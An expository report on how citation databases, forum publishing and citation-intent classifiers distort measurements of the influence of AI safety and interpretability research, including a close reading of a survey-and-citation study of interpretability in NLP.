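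Moreover, the study tested whether a publication's references lead to any record in the database, which is not what an evaluator of safety research needs to know. A reference to a safety paper passes this test whether it leads to the preprint or the conference version, so the paper's citations can still be divided between the two.

### OpenAlex since late 2025

Culbert and colleagues used a version of OpenAlex from August 2023. On 4 November 2025 its developers replaced the old system with a complete rewrite called Walden. Priem (2025), in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*, announced that Walden extracts references better and adds 190 million works from DataCite and institutional repositories. Miura posted the 24% figure three weeks later, even though the new works might have been expected to fill the arXiv gap, since arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite.

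Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the September 2025 and February 2026 versions of OpenAlex for works dated 2018 to 2024. Repository records rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while conference records fell 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Haupka gives no cause for the fall. Some of it may be a change of label, since a paper that OpenAlex now files under a repository would stop counting as a conference record. Either way, an evaluator who selects conference papers by that label will find fewer of them. References in journal articles increased, by 15% for articles published by IEEE.

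In OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), the developers said they had corrected 44 million works attributed to the wrong repository. They had yet to fix some bugs affecting arXiv, including missing PDFs, which matter because PDFs are a source of references. OpenAlex in 2026 clearly has more preprints and references than the version Culbert and colleagues tested, but these changes do not show that it now holds the arXiv papers from 2007 to 2021 that Miura found missing.

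When a database improves rapidly, counts from different dates are harder to compare. For *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, Han (2026) downloaded OpenAlex's records of the University of Arizona's 2024 output in November 2025 and again in May 2026. The number of works rose from 7,951 to 9,492, and their citations from 305,670 to 377,643. Some of the new citations came from new papers, but the 1,541 additional works reflect changes in OpenAlex's records, since 2024 had ended before the first download. A funder who saw the two totals without the dates might take the 24% rise in citations for growing influence.

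### Four hundred citations

Suppose a safety paper appears on arXiv and then at a conference, and 400 documents cite it: 220 conference papers, 120 papers that exist only on arXiv, and 60 forum posts or web pages. Of the 220 conference papers, 150 cite the preprint and 70 cite the conference version.

A database that counts citations only from proceedings and keeps separate records for the two versions of the paper shows 150 citations for the preprint and 70 for the conference version. A database that covers arXiv and merges the versions shows 340. Neither includes the 60 forum posts and web pages that cite the paper, though Google Scholar might find a few of them.

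Now suppose that 130 of the 220 conference papers are also on arXiv, and that a database covers arXiv but treats the two versions of each paper as separate papers. It would count their references twice and show 340 + 130 = 470 citations, more than the number of documents that cite the work.

| What the evaluator reads | Citations |
|---|---|
| Proceedings only, the conference version's record | 70 |
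| Proceedings only, the preprint's record | 150 |
| Proceedings only, both records added together | 220 |
| Proceedings and arXiv, versions merged | 340 |
| Proceedings and arXiv, 130 citing papers counted twice | 470 |
| All citing documents | 400 |

An evaluator could reasonably report any of the first five numbers as the paper's citation count. All five come from the same 400 documents, yet the largest is nearly seven times the smallest.

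### When the errors cancel and when they don't

Comparing papers doesn't always require their true citation totals. If a database shows 55% of the citations to each of two papers, their order and the ratio between their counts are still correct. Martín-Martín and colleagues found that ranking the highly cited engineering and computer science documents of 2006 by their Scopus counts gave nearly the same order as Google Scholar's, with a rank correlation of 0.92. For Web of Science, the correlation was 0.83. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* likewise argues that relative rankings remain reliable despite OpenAlex's low counts.

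That argument needs the losses to be about equal on both sides, and they may not be. The same study identified conference papers by DOI, excluded any labelled as posters, and found 24,248 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Ratul and colleagues, who used the official websites, found 24,797 for the same two conferences. For NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the study found 23,135 papers and Ratul and colleagues found 59,950. The larger set runs to 2025 or 2026, but the difference in periods can explain only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from papers with no DOI and full papers labelled as posters. A filter that keeps nearly all of one community's papers but only about half of another's can easily change a ranking.

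Safety agendas can differ in the same way. A second paper might also be cited by 400 documents but come from an agenda whose researchers mostly publish at conferences, so that 340 of those documents are conference papers, 50 are only on arXiv and 10 are web pages. A database limited to proceedings shows 340 citations for this paper and 220 for the first, after the first paper's two records are added together. The second paper seems to have 55% more citations, although the true totals are equal. Including arXiv and merging the versions gives counts of 390 and 340, which reduces the lead to 15%, so the gap in the proceedings-only database mostly reflects where each group publishes.

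Comparisons of citation counts within one research agenda are usually safer, because the citing papers tend to come from the same mix of venues. They can still mislead if one paper has both an arXiv record and a conference record while another has only an arXiv record.

Comparisons can also be skewed when databases date the same paper differently. In *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) used data on 2,032 leading journals, collected in October 2026, and found that OpenAlex generally dated an article by its earliest appearance and Scopus by its formal issue. If OpenAlex treats preprints similarly, a paper posted to arXiv in November 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024 would be dated 2023 in OpenAlex but 2024 in the conference's own list. An evaluator comparing papers "from the same year" could then give one group several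 extra months to collect citations.

### Checks before relying on a count

An evaluator can catch most of these errors with a few days' work.

1. Look up ten or twenty papers by hand in Google Scholar and in the database that will supply the counts. Include some that exist only on arXiv and some whose titles changed. A gap as large as the one for *Attention Is All You Need* will show up at once.

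2. Search for each paper by title as well as by DOI and arXiv number, and write down every record. Then combine the lists of citing documents and remove duplicates. Adding the records' totals together isn't enough, because the same citing paper may be in both lists or may itself have two records.

3. Take the list of accepted papers from the conference's own website, and decide in advance whether a paper's date is that of the preprint or of the conference.

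4. Measure coverage separately for each agenda. Gather about 100 documents that certainly cite its papers, from sources other than the database under test, and see how many the database has linked to the right paper. In the invented example the answers would be about 55% and 85%, and dividing the counts by them gives 220 ÷ 0.55 = 400 and 340 ÷ 0.85 = 400. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, so the corrected numbers are rough. If the sample leaves out forum posts, the correction will too.

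5. Download all the counts on the same day and keep the files, with the date and the version of the database. Treat counts for papers less than about a year old as provisional.

6. Repeat the comparison in a second database with different habits, such as Semantic Scholar after OpenAlex. If the agendas change places, report both results and don't rank them.

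## Safety research published on forums and company websites

The checks above can find papers that a database search misses, but they do little for research that never became a paper. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have posted a good deal of their work only on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or their employer's website, usually with no DOI or arXiv number to search for.

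### Why researchers post

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced a smaller site from about 2015, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a wiki entry on the related Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that the internet had made a forum the better way to coordinate researchers from many organisations.

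Researchers usually post their work to share it faster. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected and analysed the field's writing in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They write that researchers use several media to exchange ideas faster, and that this makes the field hard for newcomers to survey.

Some results are also too small or unfinished for a paper. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, shares minor findings that it doubts it will ever write up. The team asks readers to treat these findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

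Research meant for immediate use also often skips peer review. One example is the safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work on alignment safety cases from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and others. None of it had gone through formal peer review, probably because deadlines in the field are so short. Some of these documents are on arXiv, though, so databases can still index them.

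### How much research appears this way

Kirchner and colleagues found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv. Three-quarters of these documents were therefore on a site that most citation databases don't cover. The forum's share of the research was probably smaller, since a post can be just a few paragraphs long, which is rare for a paper.

The arXiv papers leaned towards applied work and the posts towards theory. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter version for forum readers, reports that most work on "alignment foundations", the more theoretical end of the field, appears on the Alignment Forum and remains insular. An evaluator who counts only indexed papers will therefore undercount some agendas far more than others. Including conference papers doesn't correct this, since interpretability, red-teaming (attacking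 models to find their faults) and alignment training account for 72% of the peer-reviewed safety papers in *Whose Safety?*.

About half of the respondents to a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research, according to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*.

These figures are four years old, and no later study seems to have repeated the count. ArXiv's share has very likely grown since. In March 2026, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presented a database of close to 4,000 papers, covering safety in general and not only alignment. Its author started with about 350 papers and gathered the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then picked out about 3,000 that were clearly about safety. This method misses documents whose references nobody has recorded,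 and the author says that blog posts are under-represented.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) instead looks for papers by organisation and author. It extends an existing collection with the metadata of papers from 35 labs, some individual authors, and organisations such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Because it gathers papers, research that exists only as a post is presumably still missing.

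The Alignment Research Dataset, which grew out of the 2022 study, does include posts. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that explains AI safety to the public, maintain it and collect text from forums, blogs, arXiv and Anthropic's interpretability site. One contributor said in the discussion of the 2026 database that the dataset's public copy was out of date and that its collection program didn't yet gather comments.

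### Citations to a post

Most citation databases have no record of a post, so they can't match references to it. No publisher deposits the post's details, and the author can change the text at any time. The same text may also be at several addresses, since Alignment Forum posts appear on LessWrong and mirror sites republish posts from both.

Author names are also a problem. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Yalvacer asked for a tool that would generate a reference for each post. The replies included an offer to review and accept such a tool if somebody wrote it, and a comment that the site often has only an author's username. Citing authors then use whatever name they have. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* lists the author of one 2022 post as "Alignment Forum". A program might still match the citation by title, if it had a record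 of the post, but nobody could credit the citation to the person who wrote the post.

Some academics aren't sure whether they should cite posts. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, someone who works on AI and law said that ideas about alignment often start on LessWrong even when mainstream authors don't cite it. Another participant compared posts to company white papers and newspaper reports, which academics cite only for some purposes.

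Ideas from forum posts can also spread without citations to the posts. One LessWrong post proposed that a language model is best understood as a simulator of many different characters. The idea later appeared in a paper in *Nature*, and researchers who first read about it there will naturally cite that paper.

### Citations from a post

A post that builds on ten papers usually adds nothing to their citation counts, because citation databases don't have its references. Most posts have no reference list and link to earlier work in the text.

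Google Scholar may miss citations even in posts that give full references. Under its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, references should be in a section headed "References" or "Bibliography", as numbered entries in a common format without commentary. *Unintentional AI safety research* gives full references to three well-known interpretability papers, but in a footnote that begins by explaining what they are examples of, so Google's program would probably fail to extract them.

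A conference paper that forum researchers discuss for months can look as if they ignored it, because citation counts miss references in forum posts. Researchers can't fix this for their own papers. Putting a forum post on arXiv gives it a record and lets its references count, but the counts still miss citations in posts that stay on the forum.

Suppose 40 arXiv papers and 120 other posts cite a post. Most databases will show no citations for the original post. If it had been on arXiv from the start, and the 40 papers had cited that version, a database with good arXiv coverage would show 40. The true total is 160 in both cases.

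### How posts get into Google Scholar

Google Scholar is the main exception, because it crawls the web. It can index a post using metadata, which are labels in the page's code that readers don't see. The labels must give the title, at least one author and the publication date. If any of these is missing, Google Scholar ignores the others and relies on the page layout, taking the largest text at the top as the title. Errors in the resulting record have a lasting effect, because correct references in other papers then fail to match it.

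The guidelines also say that a site must consist mainly of scholarly articles, which a discussion forum does not. This rule may not be very strict, since the essayist Gwern Branwen got his personal website into Google Scholar. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, he listed ten labels that got it included. He had copied them from another site and didn't know which ones mattered, but they include the three that Google requires. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented that generating a reference for each post would be easy but much less useful without getting posts into the databases, which he didn't know how to do.

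A post can also appear in Google Scholar because an indexed paper cites it, since Google Scholar creates bare entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, noticed that posts had begun to appear in search results with the wrong titles. One academic in the comments attributed this to academic articles citing the posts. A search engine specialist suggested that Google recognises scholarly writing and counts ordinary links as citations. Both explanations are guesses, and the specialist said that only Google knows how its algorithm works.

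The specialist also searched Google Scholar for everything from the EA Forum's address and got about 48 results. Google warns against using such a search to measure coverage, because it leaves out some copies and estimates the total from a small part of the index. The result is therefore good evidence only that Google Scholar listed some posts in 2022. Another commenter said that Alignment Forum posts had been appearing there for some time.

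Nobody seems to have published a newer count for any of these forums. In Yalvacer's thread, which is later than the one with Branwen's advice, participants still discuss the metadata as something LessWrong could add, so posts there are probably still indexed mostly through citations, if at all. Google suggests searching for several dozen titles to check coverage, which an evaluator could do for one agenda in an hour or two.

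### An article on Anthropic's website

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to break small transformers down into parts whose behaviour people can understand. It was published on Transformer Circuits, a site that Anthropic's interpretability team runs much like a journal. The article is among the best known in its field, but no study seems to have compared its citation counts in different databases.

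| Database | Citations to the article | Citations from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science and Scopus | Kept in the citing papers' reference lists, but linked to no record | Not counted |
| OpenAlex | Lost, unless it has a record of the article | Lost, unless it has a record with references |
| Semantic Scholar | Counted if it has a record | Counted if it has extracted the references |
| Google Scholar | Counted if references match its entry | Counted if its program can read the references |

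A paper published on a forum or company website may well have many citations in Google Scholar but very few in OpenAlex. Searching both databases for its title would show in a few minutes whether it does.

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also has a short announcement page on the company's main site, which links to the full text. A footnote in *Unintentional AI safety research* cites the article with "Transformer Circuits Thread" in place of a journal name. The same footnote gives an arXiv number for *In-context learning and induction heads*, another article from the same team and site. A database with good arXiv coverage could easily record citations to the second article but miss those to the first.

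Putting a web article on arXiv doesn't always make its citations easier to count. When a reader of the 2026 safety database asked about Transformer Circuits, the database's author replied that most of the articles had arXiv copies and were already included, but two were missing. The reader, a former member of the team, estimated that the arXiv copies had about zero citations. If that is roughly right, researchers cite the web versions, and a database that holds only the arXiv copies will show almost no citations for work that many people use.

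### Turning posts into papers

Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that many forum posts belonged on arXiv. More people would read them there, including some outside the alignment community who might build on the work or find mistakes. Visible citations would attract more readers. Authors would have a firmer claim to their ideas, and machine learning researchers would find an arXiv paper more respectable to cite than a post. Brauner thought most LessWrong posts should stay on the forum, but that submitting one that already looked like a paper could take less than an hour.

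Converting a post into a paper often takes much longer. Issa Rice logged 89 hours on turning a post about why people work on the theory of agents into a paper, after spending perhaps 20 hours writing the post. The co-author, David Manheim, estimated that his own work brought the total to nearly 150 hours. He thought much of that time went on valuable additions, such as more text, figures and citations. Adopting a scholarly style and struggling with the typesetting software added nothing of substance.

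Manheim had earlier helped turn a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it, into an arXiv paper, which took about 100 hours of extra work. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 after that, probably far more than a citation database would have shown for the post. Manheim's two most recent arXiv papers had no citations in Google Scholar about a year after he posted them. Three papers from one author are too few to show what turning posts into papers usually achieves, and nobody knows how many researchers would have used the Goodhart post if it had stayed a post.

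ArXiv can also reject submissions, as it did with Nanda's long post on grokking, in which a model that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. He submitted a PDF of the web page, and the moderators rejected it as a "blog post". Another commenter reported that one arXiv moderator had liked the content, and thought the formatting was probably a large part of the problem. Nanda then submitted a properly typeset version, and arXiv rejected that too. In January 2023 he and several colleagues posted a full paper on grokking to arXiv.

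arXiv rejected a series of posts on brain-like AI without explanation, and the writer put it on another repository, OSF. He suspected that the casual tone, the page layout or the mix of disciplines was the reason. Frequent arXiv users had an easier time. One with 28 papers there had never had a problem and usually needed less than 15 minutes per submission.

Another commenter advised against submitting anything that had taken less than 300 hours of work, and warned that automatic conversion of posts would annoy the moderators. ArXiv accepted Manheim's Goodhart paper, which had taken fewer hours of specific work, so 300 is not a firm threshold. ArXiv has since stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, as *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) notes, so posts that survey a topic now have to pass peer review first.

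In March 2026 the organisers of *An Alignment Journal* announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, arguing that peer review is a public good. They said in a LessWrong discussion of the journal that they had funding for the first year. Their plans from April include paying reviewers and having them write their own abstracts. If the journal registers DOIs, theoretical work that suits no machine learning conference could get a record that databases can match.

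### Is it worth the effort?

David Krueger, a machine learning academic, said he had urged safety researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues. They typically answered that they already talked to everyone they needed to. Krueger replied that people they had never met might have valuable expertise, and suggested funders require work that outsiders can assess. He also suspected that posting on the forum instead shielded researchers from competition, since newcomers had to go through them. Others found this implausible because anyone can follow a link to a post.

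Those who agreed with Krueger described how outsiders see forum posts. One commenter had shown some to people in machine learning, who assumed that an unknown author was unknown for a reason, or couldn't connect the argument to any code or mathematics. A researcher in the field found LessWrong posts harder to follow than academic papers. Manheim thought reviewers would quickly recognise that some apparent progress on the forum repeats earlier work.

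The main objection is that writing for conferences takes too much time. The researcher who wrote the brain-like AI series argued that, for some people, it would at least halve the time left for working things out and explaining them to colleagues, and might push them towards different questions. He thought a post in the vocabulary of machine learning could reach about as many people with far less work, since many conference papers also go unread. He emails neuroscientists whose work he discusses, and believes that many more of them know his ideas than if he had spent the time on journal papers. Manheim answered that few people are so proactive. He added that the benefits of publishing go mostly to others, so researchers who consider only the effects on themselves will publish too little.

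A smaller concern is that peer review can discourage candour, since authors who have to get past reviewers are tempted to make their results sound more original and more finished than they are. A conference would be unlikely to accept the informal remarks in *Circuits Updates*, but a team can post such remarks and also publish papers.

Nobody in this dispute had data comparing posts that were converted into papers with similar posts that were not. An arXiv preprint still seems the best choice for finished work that machine learning researchers could use, because it brings much of the visibility of a peer-reviewed paper without the wait for reviewers. The case for a preprint is much weaker when the work is a theoretical argument that only a few dozen people could use, particularly if they all already read the forum.

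### Counting citations to posts

*How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) examined scholarly citations to posts on the London School of Economics' blogs. These citations were becoming more frequent, and the Impact Blog received the most. No similar study seems to exist for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

A researcher could make a first count of citations to forum posts without much difficulty by searching Web of Science and Scopus for the forums' names and web addresses, since both databases keep references that they can't link to a record. Searching the full text of arXiv papers would find more. Both searches would miss references that give only a title, and papers that use an idea from a post without citing it.

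To find the papers that forum posts and web pages cite, a program could extract the links from a collection such as StampyAI's and match them to papers. This should be more reliable than reading typed references, because a link to an arXiv paper contains the paper's number. An evaluator should report these links separately from citation counts, since many only point to background material.

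## What a citation shows about use

Even a complete citation count, with forum posts included, would give every citation equal weight, but researchers cite earlier work for many reasons, and only some of them involve using it. Suppose a safety team publishes a method for detecting when a chatbot is lying. Later papers might cite it for any of the reasons below.

| Reason for citing | What the later paper does | What this shows about use |
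|---|---|---|
| Background | Mentions the method while introducing the topic | Little, though the method may have prompted the project |
| Use of a method | Runs the detector on a new model | Direct use |
| Comparison of results | Reports that its own detector catches more lies | The authors saw the method as a rival, and may have run it |
| Criticism | Shows that the detector fails on another company's models | The method changed what the authors worked on, although they rejected it |
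| Courtesy | Lists the method among a dozen others because reviewers expect it | Nothing |

Many citations show little about use. *All Fingers are not Equal* (2016) mentions a 1975 study that judged 40% of references perfunctory, and a 2006 study that could find no specific function for 62.7%. In its own survey, researchers called only about 16% of the references in a few of their own papers highly influential. Such answers may be unreliable. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) also relied on authors to identify their key references, and acknowledges that nobody checked how well they did so.

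The proportion also varies by field. For *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025), Arnaout, Sternlicht and colleagues had a language model classify about 70,000 citations. A citation counted as revealing impact if the citing authors adopted, built on, corrected or refined the earlier work. Such citations made up 65% of the total in psychology and 34% in computer science. Within computer science, the share was 58% for papers from the last five years and 33% for older ones, perhaps because researchers engage closely with a new AI paper and later mention it only as background. These percentages are rough, since the model classified only 69% of citations correctly in a test.

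### How Semantic Scholar labels citations

Semantic Scholar held more than 2.4 billion citations by 2023 (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023, *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*). That is too many to read, so programs label them. One program labels a citation's intent as background, method or result, and another marks some citations as "highly influential". Many studies of influence rely on these labels.

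Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019) developed the intent labels in *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*. Their program classifies a citation from the text around it. They trained it on 9,159 examples from computer science and medicine that crowd workers had labelled. They also trained it to predict which section a sentence came from and whether a sentence needed a citation. These extra tasks need no hand-labelling, and they help because, for example, citations in a methods section are often to methods.

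Two figures describe how reliable such a program is. Precision is the share of the citations it gives a label that deserve the label. Recall is the share of deserving citations that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The program's F1 score averaged 84% across the three labels on 1,861 examples that an expert had labelled. The program tended to classify too many citations as background.

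The definition of background is a bigger problem for anyone measuring influence. Cohan and colleagues decided that background could include citations to work that motivated a paper or that the paper extends. If a paper's whole approach came from a safety finding, its citation to that finding may therefore be labelled only "background". In an older set of 1,941 citations with six categories, 51% were background and another 13% were motivation, extension or future work. If these four categories were merged, about one in five "background" citations would be more than a passing mention.

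None of the three labels is for criticism. In an example from *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), a sentence reporting findings that contradict an earlier study counts as a comparison of results. Other services label disagreement separately. According to *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), the five categories in Web of Science include "Support" and "Differ", and the labels on scite.ai include "contradicting".

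People also find some citations hard to classify. *CiteFusion* (2024) notes that method and background citations are not clearly distinct, which makes the labels ambiguous. Lauscher, Ko and colleagues (2022) point out that authors often discuss a cited work over several sentences and for several reasons at once.

### How reliable the "highly influential" label is

The "highly influential" label comes from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015). An expert sorted 465 citations between computational linguistics papers into related work, comparison, use and extension. Only 14.6% were use or extension, which the researchers called important. They trained a classifier to find these from clues such as how often the later paper mentions the earlier one, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we used" appear nearby. When the classifier was set to find 90% of the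 important citations, 65% of the citations it marked as important were correct.

The classifier counts comparison as incidental, so a paper that runs a safety method only as a baseline shouldn't get the label. It also counts a shared author as a sign that the new paper extends the old one. It often does, but this rule may favour groups that cite their own work.

Later tests were much less favourable. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) compared Semantic Scholar's label with 1,783 labelled citations. The label was correct for 70.6% of them, while never marking a citation as influential would have been correct for 67.1%. Its precision was 58% and its recall 53%, so it missed nearly half of the influential citations. Arnaout and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.56 for the same classifier and 0.49 for the intent labels. Marking every citation as influential would have scored 0.69,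 although their test set had a far higher share of influential citations than ordinary papers do.

The disappointing result is partly due to a change of definition. Both tests counted corrections of earlier work as influential, while Valenzuela and colleagues looked only for use and extension. But the label probably does miss many influential citations. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found that it marked somewhat less than 15% of citations in computer science. If 14.6% of citations are truly important, the high-recall setting from 2015 should mark about 20%.

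Newer language models do better. Collison and colleagues asked models to rank all of a paper's references against one another. With GPT-5.1, this raised accuracy to 78.6%, precision to 72% and recall to 64%. The models still tended to miss influential work cited in a group with several other papers.

Some influence may leave no trace in the text. *MUSES* (2026) used a language model to find citations that helped generate new work. On human-coded examples, the model had a precision of 83% and a recall of 88%, but its labels covered only a small share of the works that authors themselves endorsed.

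Semantic Scholar's labels are useful for choosing which citing papers to read, and perhaps for comparing large groups of papers whose errors are similar. They are weak evidence that one paper influenced another.

### Interpretability and analysis at two conferences

Mosbach and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure the influence of a subfield that matters to safety. They studied how interpretability research has influenced natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. They wanted to test the common criticism that interpretability research rarely helps people build better models.

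The study covered "interpretability and analysis", defined as research meant to give a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally. This includes robustness tests and bias studies. Much of this research wasn't done for safety, so the results are a guide to safety research only where the two overlap.

The study started with all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. It then used Semantic Scholar to add every paper that cited them or was cited by them, producing a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. The conferences sort papers into topic "tracks", and 477 papers belonged to interpretability and analysis. For papers from elsewhere, a classifier predicted the track from the title and abstract.

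From March to June 2024, they also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Finally, two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of 585 papers and recorded their themes. These were 29 papers that respondents named more than once as influences, the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, and 456 other papers outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers.

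### What the citation graph shows

Interpretability papers from 2023 had a modest citation lead over machine translation papers. Their Citation Success Index was 57.1%, meaning that a random interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher that year.

Most of the citations to interpretability papers came from outside interpretability. Among conference papers whose track was known, 846 of the 2,283 citations (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. That share was in the middle of the range among the tracks compared. Any single track is a small part of NLP, so papers from other tracks can easily supply most of its citations.

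The outside citations also varied by track. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in the track on large language models and 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive or negative.

The researchers also measured *betweenness centrality*, which is high for papers that connect otherwise distant parts of the graph:

centrality of *v* = Σ σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) ÷ σ(*s*, *t*), summed over all pairs of other papers *s* and *t*

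Here σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest paths along citations between *s* and *t*, and σ(*s*, *t* | *v*) is how many of them pass through *v*. Researchers usually divide the sum by the number of pairs, which makes the values tiny in a large graph. The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median in the track on large language models, 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Centrality correlated at only 0.33 with citation counts, so it measures something that citation counts don't.

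A citation is weak evidence of use, because it connects two papers whether one borrowed the other's method or cited it only as a courtesy. Interpretability papers often study models and tasks from several areas, so they could link those areas in a citation network even if no one depends on their findings.

According to Semantic Scholar's intent labels, researchers cited the leading interpretability papers most often as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. The most-cited papers overall, however, were cited mainly for their methods. Many of them introduced popular datasets and models, which people cite because they use them.

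Background was also the largest category in Cohan and colleagues' own collection, at 58%, so its predominance here doesn't mean that interpretability is unusually marginal. Some of these background citations may reflect real influence on ideas, since the label includes motivation and extension, but we can't tell how many from the labels alone.

### New methods, but few of the most-cited papers

About 150 of the 456 highly influenced outside papers (over 33%) proposed new methods. Some of these papers proposed methods for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and cited analyses of how such examples work. Others tried to reduce bias in models and cited datasets that test for stereotypes. Mosbach and colleagues present these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't lead to better models.

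The bias example is weaker than it looks. A dataset of stereotypes counts as "interpretability and analysis" under the broad definition, but researchers can use it as a test without learning anything about how a model works inside.

Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most-cited outside papers, including those that introduced the language model BART and the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. Semantic Scholar labeled 22 of the 50 as highly influenced by interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential outside work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

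The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 33% figure is the share of papers already marked as influenced that propose a method, while the 28 of 50 figure comes from checking the most-cited papers for influence. Interpretability could easily inspire 150 methods, most of them with modest readerships, while the widely used models and datasets came from people who were mainly trying to improve performance.

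The 33% also doesn't measure how much of the field's new work depends on interpretability. To estimate that, someone would have to take a random sample of outside papers that propose methods and count how many built on an interpretability result.

Both figures depend on the "highly influential" label. Its errors probably matter most for the 22, because one marked citation to any interpretability paper was enough to count. If the label wrongly marked one in ten passing citations, and the errors were independent, a paper that cited five interpretability works in passing would have about a 41% chance of at least one false mark. The label could also have missed real influence on some of the 28. Reading the relevant passages in all 50 papers would be a better test of influence than the label.

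### What researchers said about their own work

Most respondents to the survey agreed that the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability research, but not that it would have been impossible. Because these questions were about what would have happened without the research, they come closer to measuring influence than any citation count.

Respondents also described how interpretability affected their own research.

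| Effect on respondents' work | Those who work on interpretability | Those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes how they think about what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine of the 138 respondents said that interpretability research had no effect on their work. The typical respondent outside the field used its concepts "sometimes", and the typical respondent in the field used them "often".

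Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, as did those who read more about it than about other topics and those who often used its concepts. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better and so judge it more accurately. But these respondents may also be judging a different set of papers, since someone who reads everything in a field sees many ordinary papers, while an outsider mostly sees the famous ones. The groups may also differ in research experience, in the topics they read about, and in what they mean by progress.

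Outsiders who chose to answer a survey about interpretability may also have already liked it more than outsiders in general, which would make their ratings too high. The researchers advertised on public mailing lists partly to reduce this kind of bias, but they acknowledge that the respondents may not represent the field. Of the respondents, 41% were PhD students and only five were full professors.

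One respondent raised a different objection, that the questions were about whether interpretability was useful at all, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. A funder would mainly want to know whether it was the best use.

### Where citations and the survey agree

Citation data covers thousands of researchers who would never answer a survey, but it rarely shows why they cited a work. Surveys can reveal influence that nobody cited, including that of forum posts, but they depend on people's memories and on who replies. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a conclusion that both support is more credible than one that rests on either alone.

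The survey and the hand-coded papers gave similar results about where interpretability has mattered. In the survey, 72% of respondents called it very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning, while 31% said it was not important for the engineering of large language models. Among the outside papers that interpretability had highly influenced, bias and reasoning were common themes, and advances in pre-training and model architecture were less common.

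Citation counts and respondents' answers differed on which papers were influential. Probing, which tests what information a model's internal states contain, was a theme in 24% of the papers that respondents named more than once, but in 16% of the 50 most-cited interpretability papers. Evaluation was a theme in 32% of the most-cited papers and wasn't among the leading themes in the named ones. The difference in probing could be chance, since 24% of the 29 named papers is only seven papers. Still, it would make sense for people to cite a test whenever they run it, but name a different paper when asked what changed their thinking.

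### How far the classifier distorts the results

The program that assigned papers to tracks had an F1 score of 0.61, partly because the tracks are vague and many papers could reasonably belong to more than one. Its ability to recognise interpretability papers is more relevant here. When Mosbach and colleagues checked it against 556 hand-coded papers, all the papers it labelled as interpretability were about interpretability (100% precision), but it missed more than half of the interpretability papers (42% recall).

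The researchers regard missing an interpretability paper as a cautious error because it understates the amount of interpretability work. But it also overstates outside citations, because the program counts the missed paper's citations to interpretability as coming from outside. The 63% figure avoids this problem because it uses only the conferences' own tracks, so it is safer to quote.

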